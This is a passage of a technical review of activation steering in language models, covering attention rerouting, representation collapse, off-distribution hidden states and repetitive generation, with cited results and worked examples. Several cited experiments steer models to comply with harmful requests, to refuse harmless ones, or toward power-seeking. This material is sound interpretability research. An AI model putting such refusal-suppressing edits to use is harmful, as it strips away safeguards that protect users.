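| COAST at its exact optimum | (0.70, 0.71, ±0.08) | 6% |

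COAST's result has a lower objective value in this example, but the two states have nearly merged. The practical algorithm takes a limited number of steps from the Slerp starting point, so it may stop well before the states get this close.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on four instruction-tuned models. They averaged the results over steering strengths from 0 to 180 degrees and measured accuracy on six small benchmarks.

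| Model | Steering success, Slerp → COAST | Accuracy, Slerp → COAST | Perplexity, Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% | 6.60 → 6.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% | 5.67 → 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% | 2.81 → 2.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% | 2.15 → 2.15 |

The differences are small and mixed. In theory, COAST should never have a higher cost than Slerp. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that Slerp did slightly better in some cases because the optimization steps were too large. Models steered with COAST generated text 0.9–4.0% more slowly than unsteered models.

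COAST's advantages over other methods were much larger. Its accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher than plain addition's at the same steering success, and its steering success was up to 30 points higher than Angular Steering's. But Slerp performed almost as well as COAST, so the weighting can explain little of either gain. The comparison with Angular Steering is also confounded, because Angular Steering used one direction throughout the model while COAST used a separate one at each location.

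In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between COAST's cost measure and benchmark accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. These correlations support the second-moment weighting less than their size suggests, because the data combine many steering strengths. Stronger edits raise the cost and lower accuracy, so almost any measure of an edit's size would correlate with the damage, as ρ did in Raj's tests. A better test would compare edits with the same ρ but different costs.

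## What large edits do to attention

Attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information between tokens, so an edit that disturbs it can keep a model from using information in the prompt even while the hidden states are still fairly distinct.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights. From every normalized hidden state, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. The score that token i gives to token j, which must be an earlier token or i itself, is

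sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₘ), summed over all available tokens m

The head outputs the weighted average of the values, Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ. Only differences between scores affect the weights. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's gets e² (about 7.4) times as much attention.

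Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, derive what happens when a researcher adds a fixed vector r to one of the three:

- Adding r to every key changes each of token i's scores by the same amount, qᵢ·r/√d. This cancels in the softmax, so the weights stay the same.
- Adding r to the query changes token j's score by r·kⱼ/√d, which differs between tokens. The ratio of the weights on tokens a and b is multiplied by exp(r·(kₐ − k_b)/√d).
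- Adding r to every value changes the head's output by exactly r, because the weights add up to 1.

For example, with the query (2, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores before dividing by √d are 2 and 0. Adding (3, 3) to both keys raises the scores to 8 and 6, but their difference is still 2. Adding (0, 3) to the query instead changes the scores to 2 and 3, so the second token now gets more attention than the first.

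These formulas leave out rotary position encoding, which most current models use to rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position. Torop and colleagues expect that including it would require only minor changes to their argument. But the result for keys then holds only if r is added after the rotation. If r is added before it, the extra score depends on the distance between the two tokens and doesn't cancel, so it can shift attention towards nearer or more distant tokens regardless of their content.

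### Keys and values converge

A steering vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys and values together. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces the shrinking caused by normalization through the attention formula, where it reduces the original content's contribution to every key and value.

The effect on attention scores follows by algebra. Take hidden states of equal length, a steering vector at right angles to all of them, and no position encoding. Let G be the score difference between two tokens in the unedited model. Let S be the difference that the same two keys would get from a query computed from the steering vector alone, after scaling that vector to the length of the states. In the first layer after the edit, the score difference becomes

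(G + ρS) / (1 + ρ²)

The steering vector also shifts the keys, but by the same amount for every token, so the shift cancels. The G term shrinks in proportion to 1 − the cosine similarity between the states. The S term peaks at ρ = 1 and then shrinks too. As an edit grows, it first redirects attention and then flattens it.

Suppose one token in a prompt of 100 is relevant, and its score is 5 higher than each of the others. The table shows the relevant token's share of attention for a steering vector that is neutral between the tokens (S = 0) and for one that favours the irrelevant tokens (S = −4).

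| ρ | Relevant token's share, S = 0 | Relevant token's share, S = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.7% |

An equal split would give each token 1%. With the neutral vector at ρ = 1, half of the original difference between the states remains. The relevant token still loses most of its attention, because the softmax is exponential in the scores. Attention to particular content may fail well before the hidden states look collapsed.

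The values converge as well. Once they are nearly identical, the head outputs nearly the same vector whatever its attention weights are. With rotary encoding, the model still rotates the merged keys by different amounts at different positions, so the remaining differences in attention weights come mostly from position and have little effect on the output.

These results are derived rather than measured, and they are exact only for the first attention layer after the edit, under the assumptions above. Later layers could enlarge the remaining differences, and the keys of states with different lengths shift by different amounts.

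### Attention lost from important tokens

Measurements do exist for edits to queries alone. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, call the effect attention rerouting. If λ is the steering strength and r the query steering vector, the score difference between tokens a and b changes by

λ r·(kₐ − k_b) / √d

A head's focus tokens are the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention without steering. In contexts of about 250 tokens, this set had fewer than 30. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was then steered towards power-seeking on ordinary tasks, and every head was measured at every generated token. At λ = 4, the focus tokens' share of attention fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of these measurements, and by at least 25 points in 10%. The losses grew steadily with λ.

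Some of the resulting errors look like failures to read the prompt. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a tip. The steered model replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. At λ = 5, the model made false claims of this kind in 11 of 100 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, so these claims can explain at most about half of the drop.

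An edit to the queries can act only by rerouting attention, so blocking all rerouting would remove the edit's effect. When Luo and colleagues removed the steering vector's components along the main directions in which keys vary, most of the steering effect disappeared, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variance.

Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP) removes only a few directions from the steering vector. To find them, it collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens on a set of ordinary tasks, then picks the few directions that contain 90% of the total squared length of these differences. It removes these directions only in the fifth of heads where the vector is most likely to pull attention off the focus tokens. The other heads keep the original vector.

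| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking score (1–4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 46.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |

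Luo and colleagues report that SKOP reduces capability loss by a factor of 5 to 7 while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. A simple average of the four capability scores in the table gives a factor of eight. The share of cases in which focus tokens lose at least 10 points of attention falls from 31% to 10%.

SKOP also shortens the steering vector, which could reduce damage by itself. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the same heads to the same lengths without changing their direction. These shortened vectors steered about as well as SKOP on TruthfulQA (64.5 against 64.1), but average capability was only 36.4, against 62.6 with SKOP. This is good evidence that the damage comes from particular directions in the query edit, not just from its size.

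SKOP's advantage also appears in long prompts, where the model has to retrieve a fact from a lot of irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, the unsteered model retrieved 97.8% of the facts. Query steering, with a vector for putting the reply in quotation marks, lowered this to 72.6%, while SKOP lowered it to 88.2%. At 1,000 tokens, all three were above 99%.

### Steering that works through values

Cheng and colleagues found almost the opposite for edits to the residual stream. They added difference-of-means vectors for refusal at every position in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, to make the models either refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. At each generated token, they recorded the model's attention weights without steering, then ran it with steering but forced it to use the recorded weights. Freezing attention this way reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average.

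Freezing the values instead of the attention weights reduced the steering effect by 64%. In Gemma, for instance, the steered model complied with 80% of harmful requests, compared with 74% when the attention weights were frozen and 6% when the values were frozen. Cheng and colleagues also traced which connections between components carried the effect, and almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys.

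Steering can still work when attention weights are frozen because each head adds the value projection of the steering vector to its output. The length of this contribution varies, but its direction does not depend on the prompt or the attention weights. In several heads, the direction corresponded to words about refusal or harm, such as "forbidding".

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, report a similar pattern for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added the vector for the second-to-last layer to one projection of one head at a time in the final layer. Adding it to the query or key projection made little difference, but adding it to the value projection of a single head recovered the full gain. Adding a vector after the attention step worked just as well, so the gain didn't require changing the attention weights.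 In Llama 3.1 8B, no single head accounted for the gain, but over two thirds of it remained when the vector skipped attention.

These findings are compatible with attention rerouting, because the studies edited different places and measured different things. A query edit can affect the output only through attention weights, while a residual-stream edit can also act through values, through the MLPs and directly on the final logits. Cheng and colleagues measured whether the model still refused or complied, whereas the strongest results from Luo and colleagues concern lost capability. A change in attention weights could have no effect on refusal and still make the model fail an arithmetic problem.

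Queries can also be edited more strongly than values before the text degrades. Torop and colleagues searched for the largest strength at which no more than 3% of responses were ungrammatical or incoherent, except on TruthfulQA, where they used the best-scoring strength. The limit was 3 to 8 times as high for query edits as for value edits. Adding a difference-of-means vector to the input of attention is equivalent to steering queries and values at equal strength, and its limit was close to that of value edits. When both are steered together, the value edits therefore seem to break the text while the query edits are still well below their own limit. Residual-stream edits probably behave the same way, but this is an inference.

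Attention weights play a small role in refusal steering, but this may also not hold for larger edits. Cheng and colleagues used refusal vectors at their natural length, at one layer per model. Under the formula above, rerouting keeps growing until ρ reaches 1. Repeating the freezing experiment at several values of ρ, on arithmetic and retrieval tasks as well as refusal, would show how much of the damage comes from altered attention weights.

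Even at ordinary strengths, whether steering works through attention weights or values depends on the task. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on tasks that involve following links in a graph. In one model, Ouro, full steering gave 251 correct answers out of 256. Copying only the steered attention weights into an unsteered run gave 248, and copying only the values gave none. Following a link means selecting the right token, so it makes sense that steering works through the attention weights on these tasks.

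The effect on attention also depends on how the vector is built. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) found that, in an audio-language model, a vector built from instructions clearly changed the share of attention on audio, especially in later layers, while a vector built from the audio itself left that share largely unchanged.

### Edits to the first token

The first token is often an attention sink, and in many models a massive activation gives its hidden state an extremely large norm. Adding a fixed vector therefore hardly turns that state, while rotating to a target cosine turns it as far as any other. Suppose ordinary states have norm 100, the first token's state has norm 10,000, and all are orthogonal to the concept direction. Adding a vector of norm 300 along that direction turns ordinary states by 72 degrees but the first token's by less than 2 degrees. Rotating each state to a cosine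 of 0.7 turns all of them by 44 degrees, which moves the first token's state a distance of about 7,600.

Aparin and Gaintseva did not test what happens to attention when an edit turns this token, so the consequences below are inferences.

With a fixed vector, the first token's key stays almost where it was while the keys of the other tokens converge. A head can then still distinguish the first token from the rest, even if it can no longer distinguish the rest from one another. This preserves little of the prompt. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's state points in nearly the same direction for every input, so the head mixes two nearly constant values.

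The sink can also gain or lose attention without its own state changing. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that the beginning-of-text token has shorter key vectors than ordinary tokens. Its high attention scores must therefore come from queries that point in a similar direction to its keys. A steering vector would weaken the sink if it turned those queries away from the keys and strengthen it if it turned them towards the keys.

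A rotation changes the first token's key and value directly. The closest evidence on whether this does harm comes from Shi and colleagues, who set high-gain entries in this token's attention input to zero. Zeroing up to 70% of the entries did no harm on average, but zeroing all of them lowered the average benchmark score from 64.4% to 37.9%, and MMLU from 54% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing the entries with the largest activations also did substantial damage, so the choice of entries matters as well as their number.

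However, a version of the model fine-tuned on mathematics scored about the same on GSM8K with every entry removed. A model fine-tuned with all the entries missing also recovered most of its general performance, reaching 52% on MMLU. Dependence on the first token therefore varies with training and task. These results make it plausible that rotating the first token's state would do damage, but they don't show how much, because setting a state to zero is different from rotating it.

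## Hidden states outside the usual distribution, without collapse

A model can fail after an edit even if its hidden states stay as different from one another as before. For example, applying the same random rotation to every state at one layer causes no collapse, but the output would probably be nonsense because the later layers' weights are fitted to the original directions. The rotated states are off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model produces on ordinary text.

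Hidden states can also collapse while staying within the usual distribution. For example, if an edit replaces every prompt's state with the state from one ordinary prompt, all the states become identical, but each is still one the model normally produces.

The main rival to collapse as an explanation for damage at high steering strength is that hidden states leave their usual distribution. In this account, ordinary states lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Later layers work well only near that surface, and adding a large vector moves states away from it.

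Leaving the set of ordinary states can't be harmful in itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost surely differs from every state a prompt can produce. This is because the states of all possible prompts are separate points that fill no volume, so a random shift will almost surely miss them. The proof also covers modest strengths at which steering works well. The explanation for collapse therefore has to depend on how far a state is from ordinary ones.

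*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this distance along the line through the two class means, on a scale where states without the behaviour average −1 and states with it average 1. Adding the difference-of-means vector once moves the average from −1 to 1, and adding it five times moves it to 9. For behaviours that are easy to steer, the states cluster tightly around the two means, so 9 is far outside the usual range.

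### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give the most detailed version of the manifold account. They pair each question with two written answers, one that shows the target concept (A₊) and one that shows its opposite (A₋). From the probabilities of these answers they compute two scores:

preference = ln(P(A₊) / P(A₋))

utility = ln(U / (1 − U)), where U = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

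Suppose the answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Preference is ln 3, or 1.1, and utility is ln(0.08/0.92), or −2.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −4.6. Steering has strengthened the preference for the concept but made both answers less likely.

Xu and colleagues interpret utility (U) as the ability to write a coherent, relevant answer. This is only approximately right, since U is the probability of two particular answers. A model also loses utility if it starts to phrase good answers differently.

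Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were edited with steering vectors and two kinds of weight change, using data about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. As the strength of the edit grew from zero, preference changed linearly at first, then curved and levelled off. Utility was usually highest near zero strength, fell in both directions, and then also levelled off.

To explain these curves, they assume that each state has a "validity" between 0 and 1, which measures how well later layers can process it and falls with distance from the manifold. They model the average validity at strength α as

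D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−k)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the edited state is closest to the manifold, L sets how quickly validity falls, and k sets the shape of the tail. Each of the three has one value for positive strengths and another for negative ones. The predicted scores are

preference = (sα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = c′ · D(α) + b′

The term sα is the direct push towards the concept. Utility has no such term because the steering direction is assumed to have almost no component along the direction that determines utility.

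The curves fit very well. When the edit was an added vector, R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) averaged 0.96–0.98 for preference and 0.98–0.99 for utility across the three datasets.

### Whether a good fit shows a manifold

These fits are weak evidence for a manifold. The preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters and the utility curve up to eight, while the data are smooth curves with one or two bends. Xu and colleagues also did not measure any state's distance from a manifold, so "validity" here means only whatever makes the curve fall.

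Predicting new data is a harder test. When curves fitted on training questions were applied to test questions, R² for utility under added vectors was still at least 0.96 in all but one case. Preference was less consistent, with R² mostly between 0.65 and 0.99 but once −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average every time. For weight changes, R² fell as low as −12. The utility results under added vectors show that the curve is stable across questions, but something other than a manifold could still cause it.

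Normalization alone produces the same formula. Take a linear readout w of a state that an edit has shifted by αv and normalization has scaled to length 1. Let h⊥ be the part of h at right angles to v. Then

w·(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = (w·h + α w·v) / ‖h⊥‖ · (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−1/2)

with α₀ = −h·v / ‖v‖² and L = ‖h⊥‖² / ‖v‖². This is the preference curve with k = 1/2 and b = 0. If w is at right angles to v, the α term drops out and leaves the utility curve. The derivation uses only the length of the edited state and makes no assumption about where ordinary states lie.

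In the earlier example of ten states at right angles, D is exactly the factor by which normalization shrinks the distances between states. It is 0.71 at ρ = 1 and 0.32 at ρ = 3. The curve that Xu and colleagues attribute to falling validity could therefore equally describe gradual collapse. This doesn't prove that normalization is the cause, because a real model's log-odds are not a linear readout of one normalized state. Fitted values of k near 1/2, with an L that matches the lengths of the states and the vector, would support that explanation.

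The manifold account also does not easily explain the position of the peak. Under that account, unedited states should have the highest validity, yet small edits sometimes raised utility. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unedited states may lie slightly off the "utility manifold". In the formula derived from normalization, the peak moves away from zero whenever h has a component along v.

The weight changes offer some support for the manifold account. Changing a weight matrix by αΔW adds αΔWh to the output. This term differs from prompt to prompt, so even a very large change need not make all states alike, yet utility fell much as it did with a fixed vector. However, ΔW could still push most prompts in a similar direction, which could be checked by comparing the edited states.

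Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design SPLIT, a training method that rewards preference while keeping both written answers likely. On the ten-concept data, SPLIT's combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.65 out of 2 in both Gemma and Qwen. The best earlier vector method scored 1.56 in Gemma and 1.64 in Qwen. The training objective doesn't include distance from a manifold, so these gains don't depend on the manifold account being true.

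### A limit on distance

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use distance to choose a separate steering strength, α, for each token and layer. They collect last-token states from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, and keep the main directions of variation that together cover 40% of the variance. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of these states. A displacement adds less to this distance along directions where the states vary more. The method picks the largest α that keeps the edited state within the distance that contains 95% of the collected states.

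For a two-dimensional example, let the target states have mean (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. The Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((x₁ − 4)² + (x₂ / 3)²)

The point (7, 0) is 3 units from the mean and has d = 3. The point (4, 6) is twice as far away but has d = 2, because the target states vary more in that direction. With a limit of 2.5, only the second point counts as in-distribution. For the steering vector v = (4, 0), the method gives:

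| Original state | Chosen α | Edited state | d after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.625 | (6.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| (0, 6) | 1.375 | (5.5, 6) | 2.5 |
| (0, 9) | 1 | (4, 9) | 3 |

In the first two rows, α is the larger solution of the quadratic equation d² = 2.5². In the last row, no strength brings the state within the limit, so the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with a fixed strength of 1 and with MERA, a method that sets the strength from a linear classifier and has no such limit. One task was to make six models answer harmful requests. A positive score is the share of failures that steering corrected, and a negative score is the share of successes it turned into failures.

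| Model | Measure | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | Fixed α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Score | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Perplexity | 7.9 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Score | 0.86 | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 5.4 | 27.5 | 5.0 |

MERA's average strength in Gemma-2-2B was 0.28 on this task, against 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering, and MERA's text broke down. But a fixed strength of 1 did almost as well on this task as In-Distribution Steering's adaptive strength, and had lower perplexity. The adaptive strength has a clearer advantage across all three text-generation tasks, averaging 0.43 to 0.64 depending on the model, against 0.26 to 0.41 for the fixed strength.

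These results show that limiting strength prevents damage. We would expect the same if collapse caused the damage, since a smaller α leaves more of the difference between states. The limit itself doesn't rule out collapse, because an edit that moved every state to exactly (4, 0) would give each a distance of zero and make them all identical.

Other methods edit only some states. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, change a token's hidden state only if its component along an honesty or compassion direction falls below a boundary, and set that component to a value based on aligned responses. In Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, this preserved general capabilities better than adding a vector at every token and led to less repetition in long conversations. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026)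 edits the outputs of attention heads only when they drift away from those recorded during correct answers, and reports better results than Angular Steering in mathematics, coding and molecule generation. The advantage of both methods could come simply from editing fewer states.

### Moving edited states back

A generative model can learn the distribution of hidden states without assuming that it has a particular shape. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion hidden states from Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training data. Here each example is a mixture of a real state z and random noise ε,

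(1 − t) z + t ε

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The diffusion model learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the real state to the noise, and can then work backwards in small steps.

The correction method adds the steering vector as usual, then mixes the steered state with an equal weight of noise (t = 0.5). The diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps and fills in what the noise hid with values typical of ordinary states, while much of the steering effect survives.

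This procedure does little harm to unedited states. Noising and then denoising them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by 0.05, while replacing them with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.20.

At the same level of steering, the correction gave more fluent text for sparse autoencoder features, three personality traits and positive sentiment. It helped most when the steering vector was about as long as the average state or longer (ρ of about 1 or more). For a sentiment prompt beginning "Also last year, the government announced plans", ordinary steering at ρ ≈ 1.2 produced a number with a long string of zeros, while corrected steering at ρ ≈ 1.6 produced plans for a 1,000 km railway line.

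The improvement fits the manifold account but doesn't rule out collapse. Denoising pulls the component along v back towards its usual range, so the next normalization shrinks the differences between states less. The denoised text could also be fluent without depending much on the prompt. Comparing states from different prompts before and after denoising would separate these effects.

Some of their examples look like damage without collapse. In one, the prompt asked for advice on a trip to Okinawa, and they steered at ρ ≈ 0.8 with a feature for changes in statistics. The model wrote a confused passage about a suspension bridge in Okinawa, 200 metres above the sea but only 10 metres long. The text is badly wrong but still about the user's topic. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

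### Harmless and harmful divergence

Even a small edit can create an unusual state by combining ordinary parts. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They also found that three common techniques produced states that diverged from natural ones: mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and swapping parts of states between prompts.

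Such divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For a weight matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to all the later layers together. A change is in their "behavioural null-space" if it never alters the output for the inputs in question. Doubling a state's length is a partial example, since the next layer receives the same input but later updates change the longer state's direction less.

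Divergence becomes harmful when it activates a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. The third unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network's third unit is 0 for all four states. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit is now 0.5 and the other two are 0. The network outputs "A", as intended, but only because the third unit is active, which never happens for ordinary class A states.

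An edit that moves a hidden state outside the usual distribution can have effects that an ordinary test would miss. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After the edit, the network chooses C when that number exceeds 0.75, rather than the 1.25 required with an unedited state. The edit therefore appears to work in some contexts but fails in others.

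The example also shows how damage could grow with strength. If the vector is scaled by α before it is added, the third unit's output is 1.5α − 1 once α passes 2/3. At α = 5 the output is 6.5, while no unit exceeds 0.5 on the ordinary states. In a transformer, normalization bounds the input to each layer, so the effect would level off. A plateau at high strength could therefore result from either this mechanism or collapse.

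Evidence that divergence from natural states predicts failure comes mainly from synthetic data. In a small network, Grant and colleagues trained some edits only to produce the right output, and others only to keep edited states close to natural ones with the same intended content. The edits trained for closeness worked better on unfamiliar classes, and the amount of divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. They have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence in a language model.

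### Steering along a curve

The clearest evidence for the manifold account comes from edits that stay between ordinary hidden states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop with the days in order.

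They then replaced the model's state with a series of points between two days, either along the loop or along the straight line between them. On a perfect circle of radius 10, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 2.2 from the centre and so 7.8 from the nearest point on the circle, although both ends of the line are ordinary states.

The model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between along the loop. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from a second curve, fitted to the model's normal outputs. The total deviation was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 for people's ages. Steering along a curve rather than a straight line reduced the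 total deviation by an average factor of 2.8 across four tasks.

Collapse can't easily explain this difference. Each method inserts the same target state for every prompt, so both remove differences between prompts at that position. The outputs differ because of where the target lies.

They also ran the test in reverse, searching for hidden states that make the outputs follow their normal curve. The resulting paths followed the curve through ordinary states more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, R² was 0.77 for these paths and 0.42 for straight lines, and for ages it was 0.47 and 0.24.

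These tasks have answers with a natural order, and the edits never go beyond ordinary states. The results show that unusual states can cause unusual outputs, but not what happens when an added vector is several times longer than the state. Fitting the curve also requires labelled answers, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) avoids this by learning the manifold from the hidden states.

### Predictions that separate the two accounts

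| Measurement | If the states have collapsed | If the states are off-distribution but distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − cos between different prompts' states, after normalization | Close to zero | Can stay near its unedited value |
| Next-token probabilities after different prompts | Nearly the same | Still different, even if all are poor |
| Damage at ρ = 0.5 | Usually small | Can be severe |
| Two vectors with the same ρ and the same overlap with the common mean | Similar damage | Possibly very different damage |

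Moderate strengths are the most informative. A very large added vector makes states nearly identical and also takes them far from ordinary ones, so either effect could explain broken text. At ρ = 0.5, a vector at right angles to the ten example states leaves 80% of the original 1 − cos between them. If the text is already broken at that strength, the loss of differences at the edited layer is unlikely to be the main cause.

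Two results from earlier sections fit the off-distribution account better. Perplexity rose 150-fold after strong rotation, and Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik found that query edits of equal length did very different amounts of damage.

The comparison of hidden states has to include layers after the edited one. An off-distribution state could activate a normally inactive pathway that adds the same large update for every prompt. The states would then be distinct at the edited layer but nearly identical a few layers later, and moving them off-distribution would have caused the collapse.

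## From altered hidden states to repetitive or broken text

The mechanisms described so far operate within one forward pass, which produces the probabilities for a single token. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes, and each depends on the text the earlier ones produced. An edit that does little harm to one prediction can therefore lead to generation collapse, where the output turns into loops, fragments or nonsense.

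### The loop, token by token

When a researcher adds a steering vector at every position, each new token goes through the same cycle:

1. The edit adds αv to the hidden state at the last position.
2. Every later layer computes a key and a value from the edited state and stores them in the key-value cache, where later tokens can attend to them.
3. The final state gives next-token probabilities that favour words related to the vector, and the decoding procedure picks one.
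4. The chosen word becomes the new last position. It attends to the stored keys and values, and the edit adds αv to its state too.

Each position receives αv only once, so the vector doesn't accumulate, and ρ is about as large at the 200th token as at the first. But as generation continues, more of the text consists of words that the edit made more likely, and more of the cache comes from edited states. Those words and cache entries remain even if steering is switched off halfway through.

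Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, call the result "oversteering", in which small changes compound across layers and time steps. To avoid this, they change the stored keys and values of one prompt token, once, before the reply begins. Their benchmark scores hardly test whether this prevents oversteering, though, because ordinary steering did no damage at the tuned strengths. Llama-3.1-8B solved 76.5% of GSM8K problems with ordinary steering, 75.8% with cache steering and 76.3% with no steering.

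### Why small errors grow

Suppose steering raises the chance of a bad token from 0.1% to 1% per step. Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one bad token rises from 26% to 95%, even if the steps are independent.

Feedback makes this worse, because a bad token also changes the predictions that follow it. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, illustrate this with a point that moves left or right at random. The average of its past positions biases the next move towards the side where it has spent more time. A temperature setting controls how random the moves are. The point wanders everywhere above a critical temperature and gets stuck on one side below it.

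A similar invented model can include steering. Let x be the share of recent words that belong to the steered concept, and let the log-odds that the next word belongs to it be s + 6x − 4. Here s is the direct push from the vector and 6x is the influence of the context. A text that starts with no such words settles at these shares:

| Push s | Share without the 6x term | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
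| 0 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| 1.4 | 6.9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 7.6% | 96% |

Raising s from 1.4 to 1.5 barely changes the direct effect on a single prediction. But at 1.5, each concept word makes another likely enough that their share of the text keeps growing until almost nothing else is left. Real text is less regular, but the example shows how a slightly stronger edit could turn readable text into a loop.

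Measured growth along real texts is more gradual. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered models using difference-of-means vectors with α = 3. At each position, they measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions, which is the average log ratio between the two sets of probabilities. It roughly doubled over the sequence in Qwen2.5-7B and grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about 19 nats, so a typical token from one distribution was about 180 million times less probable under the other. When the divergence grows, steering is changing later predictions more than earlier ones, but the text could be getting worse or just more strongly steered.

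A small part of the vector caused most of the gap in Llama. Azizi and colleagues looked for "sharp" directions, along which a slight change to the vector can alter the output a lot and unpredictably. In Llama, these directions accounted for only 2.6% of the vector's squared length, but removing them cut the gap by a factor of 3 to 4. Removing them shortens the vector by just over 1%, so ρ barely changes, and differences at the edited layer should shrink by almost as much as before. Representation collapse at that layer therefore can't explain most of the gap.

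Steering fewer tokens also reduces the damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered, while steering a random half of them kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction in Llama 3.1 8B. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared random selection with a controller that steers mostly where the recent text lags behind the target. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B, steered away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions:

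| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Share of three-word sequences that recur | Share of two-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Half, chosen by the controller | 23.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
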